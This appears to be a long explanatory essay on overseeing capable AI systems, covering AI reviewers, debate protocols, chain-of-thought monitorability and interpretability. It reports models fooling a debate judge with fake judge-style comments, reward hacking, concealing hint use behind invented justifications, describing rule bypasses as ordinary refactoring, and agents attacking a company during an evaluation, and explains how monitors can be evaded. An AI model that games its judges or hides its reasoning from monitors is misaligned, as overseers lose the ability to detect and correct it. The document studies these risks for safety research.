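A review that confirms no faults is weak evidence that the change is sound if the critics are good at catching textbook bugs but the change depends on the firm's own rules, such as those for refunds. The reviewer should give the critics those rules and ask about them directly. Even then, if the change contains four serious faults and the critics have an independent 80% chance of catching each, they will catch all four only 41% of the time. So the critics still help more with rejecting a change than with approving one.

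### Whether a person still checks anything

Software developers disagree about how much a person should still do. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while Debian, a free operating system, requires human review of every change. In their own survey, 71% of developers said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. An AI reviewer can't make these judgements about the whole unless somebody has told it what the firm wants.

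Below that level, the human check can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published research papers. One was impressed that the AI had found an error in a paper's code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. Another used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to check whether an AI reviewer's criticism was valid. A third thought a criticism seemed correct but could not be certain without reading all the code. The second scientist recorded a verdict, but an AI may have supplied most of the evidence for it.

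Leike and colleagues expected people to do a smaller share of the evaluation as they came to trust their assistants, much as a chief executive relies on managers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chief executive also has customers and outside auditors who may notice a problem that every manager has missed, while AI reviewers built from the same model may all miss it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system's criticism of its own work is not necessarily an independent check. It mentions a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

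To check more than the AI reviewers' combined report, a person must be able to open any part of the work, choose some parts the reviewers did not point to, and run tests that don't depend on any model's opinion. This requires a record of what the system did. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the records or settings needed to reproduce a run.

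With such a record, a reader can quickly trace one doubt down to the smallest questions. If each question divides into ten, three rounds of division produce 1,000 small questions, and a reader can get from the top to any one of them by reading four items. Knowing which of the 1,000 to choose is the hard part. In debate, an opposing AI system has an incentive to lead the reader to the one with the fault.

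## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone decides which system wins. Like decomposition, debate divides a large question into small ones, but here an opponent chooses which small question the person examines. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems. The rules are simple:

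1. Both systems receive the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

In one example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If that is true, the second system wins. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, prices and many other destinations, with arguments for and against each. The debate follows only one line of argument, and a system that changes the subject, for instance by proposing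 Hawaii instead, concedes defeat.

### Following one dispute to the end

Irving and colleagues also describe a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. In a small version, a system called Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, she has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong.

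| Alice's claim | Her count for each half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

In each round, the judge checks that Alice's two counts add up, and at the end checks whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. Her false total forced her to give a false count for at least one half in every round, until she had to defend a false claim about a single number. If she had given the right total, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, so her best strategy is to be honest from the start.

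With 16 numbers, the debate saves the judge hardly any work. But each doubling of the range adds only one round, so for about a billion numbers the judge does 30 additions and tests one number.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge needs to read in general. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs:

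bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

The judge reads 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates, and 33 for one with a billion. The number can't be much lower, because the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n input bits.

The judge's 23 bits contain no information about most of the other gates. They are enough only because the judge can assume that Bob would have pointed out any error. When Bob accepts Alice's work, the judge relies almost entirely on Bob's ability and incentive to object.

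### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues compare debate with other kinds of supervision by replacing the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time. On its own, this program can solve only the problems in P. If one AI system gives it a short proof to check, it can solve the problems in NP. Each further turn extends what it can solve. With a polynomial number of turns, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs with a single prover can solve. In an interactive proof the verifier has to generate random questions, whereas in debate the opposing AI system supplies the questions.

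The theorem assumes optimal play, where both systems always find the best argument, even if finding it would take an impossible amount of computing. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the small question at the end, which is true of a program by definition but not of a person. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. They compare a debate to a game of Go between two professionals, where an amateur may not understand any of the moves but can still count the score at the end.

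Whether debate works with people depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says this has to be tested separately in each setting. Its own test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels of each image, and two AI systems that could see the whole image chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is an easy case for honesty, because a system could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about its colour.

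### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters at first used vague language and decided later what they had meant. Barnes and Christiano's remedy for AI systems is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer.

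Researchers studying debate had no remedy for a problem they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can prove that it isn't prime by using a standard test, which doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

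1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. It is therefore prime.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which. If both sides keep dividing their arguments into smaller steps, nearly every step the judge looks at in either argument will be correct.

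A judge could see through this particular trick because factoring is known to be harder than testing whether a number is prime. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics problems, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they studied. To construct such an argument, a debater repeatedly chooses a supporting claim that would be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many such choices, the debater is either defending the truth or relying on several false claims, and doesn't need to know which ones are false.

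A judge can't identify the dishonest debater by the length of the argument alone. Two of their honest arguments had already reached about 30 steps each with less than half worked out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. They give examples but no success rates, so we can't tell how often obfuscation would win. They conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

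They doubt that many important decisions have such arguments. An expert may be right to feel 90% confident because of long experience, yet be unable to write down a case that a layperson could check step by step. The same difficulty could arise for an AI system that has learned from far more experience than any person has.

### Two responses to obfuscation

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. The basic version works like the circuit example:

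1. Alice writes out the whole computation in steps, including any that need a human judgement.
2. Bob goes through the steps and points to one that is wrong.
3. The judge decides whether that step is correct.

Because every step is written out and can be tested separately, Bob can find an error with about as much work as it took Alice to write the steps. But this only works if someone can write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be too long for any AI system to produce, even when the system has a short way to reach the answer that only another AI could follow. The debaters then have to divide the claim into smaller claims without writing everything out, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

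The same three researchers responded to that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Here the second system, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two systems repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

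Suppose the prover gives 20 subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a probability of 95%. The prover can beat it only by judging some subclaim more accurately. We can treat this as a series of bets in which the prover wins 5 points for backing a true subclaim and loses 95 for backing the false one. If it backed all 20, it would win 19 × 5 = 95 points and lose 95, for a net of zero. A prover that can't locate its own flaw therefore has no advantage, and the estimator can treat the conclusion as doubtful without identifying the error.

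The same caution can harm an honest prover. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 correct steps a probability of 99.9%, the whole argument gets a probability of only 37%. The honest prover would have to show that 99.9% is too low for some step, which is very hard when the correct figure is only a tenth of a percentage point higher. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that the honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities are slightly off. With such an argument, an honest debater can win using about as much computing as its opponent. It is unclear how many true answers have a stable argument, and the person still has to judge the final claim correctly.

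### When the debaters have read something the judge has not

Some experiments give the debaters a text that the judge can't see. Others let the judge see everything but use debaters more capable than the judge. The hidden text is a fair model of a reviewer who has no time to read 10,000 lines of code, and the difference in ability is a better model of a reviewer who wouldn't understand them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of the early experiments, which used questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton,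 Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues did get good results with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

These successes may have had little to do with judging arguments. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can also read the story, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passage. Such quotes are still useful to a reviewer who is short of time, because finding the relevant passage is most of the work. If a debater quotes line 7,214 of a program, the reviewer can look it up in seconds.

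### When the debaters are only more capable

Debate has worked less well when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge to answer directly.

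Elasky and colleagues looked at when debate helps. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A copy of the proposer acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a version without a critic, in which the proposer defended its answer. The score in the table averages how well the judge recognised right answers and how well it recognised wrong ones.

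| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more right answers than before. In each, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

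Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing a judge one independent critique helps, but it barely tests the idea that a debate narrows a dispute round by round.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people as well as models. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few of the participants would know, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The models in the table followed the same procedure without being told what to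 believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who talked to a single adviser did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

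The result for people is encouraging but less impressive than the size of the gain suggests. Guessing would give 50% on average, and the percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so guessing could easily produce a score of 57.6%. The group also happened to start well below 50%, so some of its improvement may be only a return towards the average. Other groups also improved after reading a debate, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation. Even so, a reviewer who is right 58% of the time is not much use to a firm.

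Carro and colleagues found that people's verdicts were more accurate when combined. A vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A firm could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, although only 28% of verdicts met a threshold of 85.

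### Training with debate

All these experiments used existing models as debaters. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, in which the judge faces systems that have learned what persuades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2026 with mathematics problems about as hard as those in an American school olympiad. A model in the role of Alice wrote a solution, and the same model in the role of Bob argued that it was wrong. A weaker model then gave eight verdicts. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in Alice's favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

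Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge by adding comments to her solutions that were made to look as if the judge or Bob had written them. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she did not learn to do this, and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but her accuracy also stayed high afterwards. This matters more because developers can't tell when to stop training without an answer key.

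However, this worked only when the researchers limited Bob to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce debaters that fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply undid part of the damage.

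They also gave Bob the correct answers and trained him separately to persuade the judge of the true verdict. He made slow progress, even though he could learn to recognise correct solutions himself.

### Whether truth has the advantage

Debate is supposed to favor the truth because a liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while an honest opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. Obfuscated arguments weaken this argument in theory. A more practical worry, from research on persuasion, is that the judge may not respond to the truth when the honest debater points it out.

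In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with some of the most persuasive people they could find. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had members of the public chat by text about British political issues with either an AI system or a person. The people included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

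The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 factual claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Listeners also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

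These conversations show that a judge can't be expected to notice false claims without help. They don't show that a liar would win a debate, because there was no opposing debater and most of the questions were about policy and had no right answer. An equally persuasive opponent could point out the false claims, and persuasion on one side might cancel out persuasion on the other. The DeepMind experiment suggests that this doesn't happen automatically, since Bob overwhelmed the judge even though Alice was the same model.

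In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read and judged an AI-written debate between two opponents about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement, such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. Verdicts shifted towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. This is direct evidence against relying on human judges, but two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, and they didn't change the opponent's speeches to respond to the technique, so the opponent couldn't expose it.

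People in this study were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first. Speaking order may have had little to do with this. There were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

*Confirmation bias (2025)* adds that people who believe an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't. Debate partly guards against this because the judge can't defer to both sides, but the judge may still defer to whichever side sounds more expert.

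Short statements seem to help. A word limit kept Bob from overwhelming the judge, and limits on length and speed removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

It probably matters even more that the dispute ends in something the judge can test. In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right more often than the others, though they may just have been better at the task. For the 10,000-line change, a critic who claims the new version breaks something could be required to give an input on which the old and new versions produce different results, so that neither system's eloquence affects the outcome.

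A debate about a forecast may never reach a claim the judge can check. Two systems that disagree about whether a government will fall within a year might narrow the dispute to whether one minister is likely to resign. The official judging the debate would have a smaller question to answer, but still couldn't test the answer before acting on it.

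## The model's own reasoning text as something to read

An official who can't test an AI system's forecast before acting on it could at least look at how the system arrived at it. Many current models write a long chain of thought, or working, before they answer. It includes guesses, abandoned attempts and rough arithmetic. A report is different, because the model writes it for a reader once the work is done.

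*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, developers mostly reward a model's final answer and don't score its working. Training changes the working only as far as that leads to better answers, so the working can contain things that training has discouraged in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models exploiting a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack" in their working.

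People can't read much of a model's reasoning text, since a single agent may write as much as nine people can read in the same time. Usually another AI model, called a monitor, reads the reasoning and flags suspicious parts. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the first model did and why.

### Why the working starts out readable

Models first learn language from text that people wrote, so they tend to use words in their reasoning text much as people do. On hard problems, this text also contains real reasoning because of how the models are built. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 calculations, each depending on the one before, and a model has 100 layers that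 can each do one. The model needs at least ten passes and has to write something down between them.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, models have to write out some of their reasoning, and that people can normally understand it. Models often do the same on easier tasks, but from habit, which is less dependable. In both cases, the text may leave out some of the reasoning that mattered. The group of roughly 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls monitoring this text a promising but fragile safety measure.

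### What can make it harder to read

Rewarding a model only for its final answer does nothing to keep its reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which models trained this way drifted from readable English. In the experiments described earlier, Kirchner and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also found that training for correctness alone could make reasoning harder to follow or less complete.

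Pressure for brevity can have a similar effect, because every token takes time and costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of terse reasoning by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was asked what Lorentz factor, a measure of speed, would let two-thirds of the particles in a beam reach a wall, given that a third reach it when the factor is 20. Its entire calculation was "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". A physicist can check this in seconds, but other readers wouldn't know that the formula comes from the exponential decay of the particles. The example isn't typical, because the researchers had also told the model to alternate capital and lowercase letters, and it was apparently trying to avoid letters.

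The readable words in that example were all about the odd instruction, but the answer depended on the cryptic line. Readability alone therefore doesn't show which parts of the working matter. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the working and seeing whether the answer changes. If deleting a garbled passage makes no difference, the answer probably didn't depend on it. If accuracy falls, the passage was useful to the model even though people couldn't follow it.

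*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade written reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This is easy to run, but written reasoning can score well on both without being faithful to how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

Models can also reason without words. A looped Transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before writing each token. Ten layers repeated eight times allow 80 steps of calculation per token, and the intermediate results are vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies finding that looped Transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing.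 OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra and says it limited the amount to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

### Whether the text shows what influenced the answer

Researchers can use hints to test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning text. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

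In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models mention in their reasoning text the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead of writing that they had followed the hint.

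At these rates, a reader learns little when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints influenced half of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in a quarter of those cases. Hints would still have influenced 43% of the answers whose reasoning mentioned no hint.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can affect the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This is a reasonable objection to calling all those explanations unfaithful, but the reader of a forecast would still need to know that something had pushed the model towards its conclusion.

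The hint experiments also used questions that models could often answer without writing out much reasoning. The case for monitoring is stronger on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, but newer models can do more and more tasks without doing so.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's written reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's main tests, a model does a task and a monitor then answers a question about it, such as whether a change to the prompt affected the model's answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, defines the score as the share of cases the monitor flags when the true answer is yes, multiplied by the share it clears when the true answer is no. A monitor that flags 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72, and one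 that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

Monitors scored lower on Astra's reasoning than on Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap was smaller when both models wrote at length, but it didn't disappear. On some health questions, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave explanations that seemed unrelated to that influence. Astra's wording was also vaguer in places. When the models got around a rule in a coding task, Sol's reasoning was more likely to describe this as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described it as ordinary reorganisation of the code.

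Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by giving models instructions about the reasoning text itself, such as to use only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly. A factual question like this may not need written reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do the same on tasks that do.

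This was a quick reversal from March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning text as a reassuring limitation. The study behind it found that reinforcement learning reduced this control by a factor of more than ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it, and that architecture changes didn't cause the increase.

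Much of the decline may therefore come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before reinforcement learning can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these imperfect signs of monitorability but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. A blog post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), also collects evidence that better text prediction goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even harder to monitor through its written reasoning in some tests, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's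 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But as the reasoning text becomes less informative, that conclusion has to rest more on other evidence, and OpenAI calls for methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

### Why grading the working can make it less informative

If the working shows a model cheating, the obvious response is to penalise the model for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program earns 10 points if it passes its tests. The model passes 30% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats. Developers then subtract 4 points whenever the working mentions cheating:

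| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 3 |
| Cheats, and the working mentions it | 5 |
| Cheats, and the working does not mention it | 9 |

Raising the penalty to 7 points would make honest work score higher than open cheating, but cheating without mentioning it would still score highest. Training would tend to teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it, so the developers would lose the evidence that had alerted them.

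The same can happen when developers reward reasoning for being short, polite or free of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues point out that even if developers don't grade the reasoning directly, raters who see it while judging answers may still shape it through their preferences. Showing the reasoning to users might let them report problems, but it could also push a company to train the reasoning to look safe, so the paper makes no recommendation on this. Korbak and colleagues also allow that supervising the reasoning could make models safer, which might be worth some loss of information.

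Developers could also reward the working for being informative instead of for looking good. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If four answers are equally likely, working that settles which one the model will give carries two bits of information about the answer, while a paragraph that would fit any of the four carries none. This reward doesn't require a monitor, so a model can't earn it by writing text that merely satisfies a monitor.

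Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models. Other training had made the models' reasoning text less informative, in one case by compressing it. Monitorability improved in all three. With other models, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses. The method doesn't fully solve the problem of hidden influences, because reasoning text can reveal what a model will answer without revealing what influenced that answer.

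### Readable working or a separate report

Developers could try to keep a model's reasoning text readable by leaving it ungraded, limiting how much the model reasons in vectors instead of text, and going back to an earlier version if further training makes the text less informative. Or they could let the reasoning take any form and require a separate report that a person can check.

A model's readable reasoning may contain information that nobody thought to ask for in a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. The reasoning can also help distinguish an honest mistake from deliberately poor work when the result looks the same. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought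 monitorability* states that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

A separate report is a better choice when it can include a certificate, because a certificate can be checked regardless of how the system found the answer. Developers could then keep the efficiency of wordless reasoning. They could also avoid much of the legibility tax, which Kim and Lee tried to do by having a translator rewrite a finished solution. A report can also improve while the reasoning text gets worse. On some of the health questions where Astra's reasoning text hid an influence, its final answers acknowledged that influence more often than Sol's did.

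Working can also mislead its reader, even another AI model. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of them. When it also received the full working, it missed 51%, as Exame reports. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI hasn't published the number of records. Models from the same family may share blind spots. The result conflicts with OpenAI's tests, in which monitors that saw the working did substantially better than those that saw only actions. This conflict is a reason to test each monitor with and without the working.

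For code and mathematics, a separate report with tests or a proof is usually a better basis for accepting a result than the model's reasoning text. A forecast has no equivalent test or proof, so if the reasoning became unreadable, readers would lose evidence that a report can't replace. The same is true when a firm has to decide whether to keep trusting a system.

The two policies conflict only when keeping the working readable would slow the model or reduce its ability too much. Otherwise a developer can leave the working ungraded and still require a report. If the working becomes unreadable, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate it. Someone would then have to show that the translation was faithful, which is hard without being able to read the original.

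### Putting internal states into words

Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal calculations directly, whether or not it writes anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how an internal pattern affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern generally makes the word "France" more likely later on, the lens labels it "France", even if the model never writes the word.

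A plausible label could be wrong, so researchers have to test it by changing the pattern. Suppose a model answers a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, and the lens shows "Peru". If researchers replace that pattern with the one for Japan and the answer changes from the sol to the yen, the model was probably using the original pattern to represent Peru. If the answer stays the same, the pattern may have been present without affecting it. Researchers also need to count how often the lens shows a concept that the model isn't using, since a long list of words will usually include a few that seem to fit.

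Anthropic reports that the patterns found by the lens affect how well Claude performs tasks that depend on them. When the researchers blocked all of these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. This is good evidence that the patterns matter as a group, but it doesn't show that each label is right. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so people outside Anthropic can at least try the method.

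The lens would give the official with the forecast much less than an argument. The word "election" might appear because the model predicts an election, because it has ruled one out, or because the question mentioned one. The lens also finds only what a model could put into words, so it would probably miss distinctions that people have no words for.

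## Testing whether readers catch errors and understand

To find out whether a channel works, researchers have to compare readers' verdicts with the truth, which they can't do when nobody on hand can judge the output. They can instead test readers on work whose faults are known, either because experts elsewhere can judge it or because the researchers inserted the faults themselves.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

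In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which an AI model's ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. Non-experts use the model to do the task, following whatever method of oversight the researchers want to test. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the results are good.
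3. Experts score the results.
4. If the score is poor, the researchers change the method and start again.

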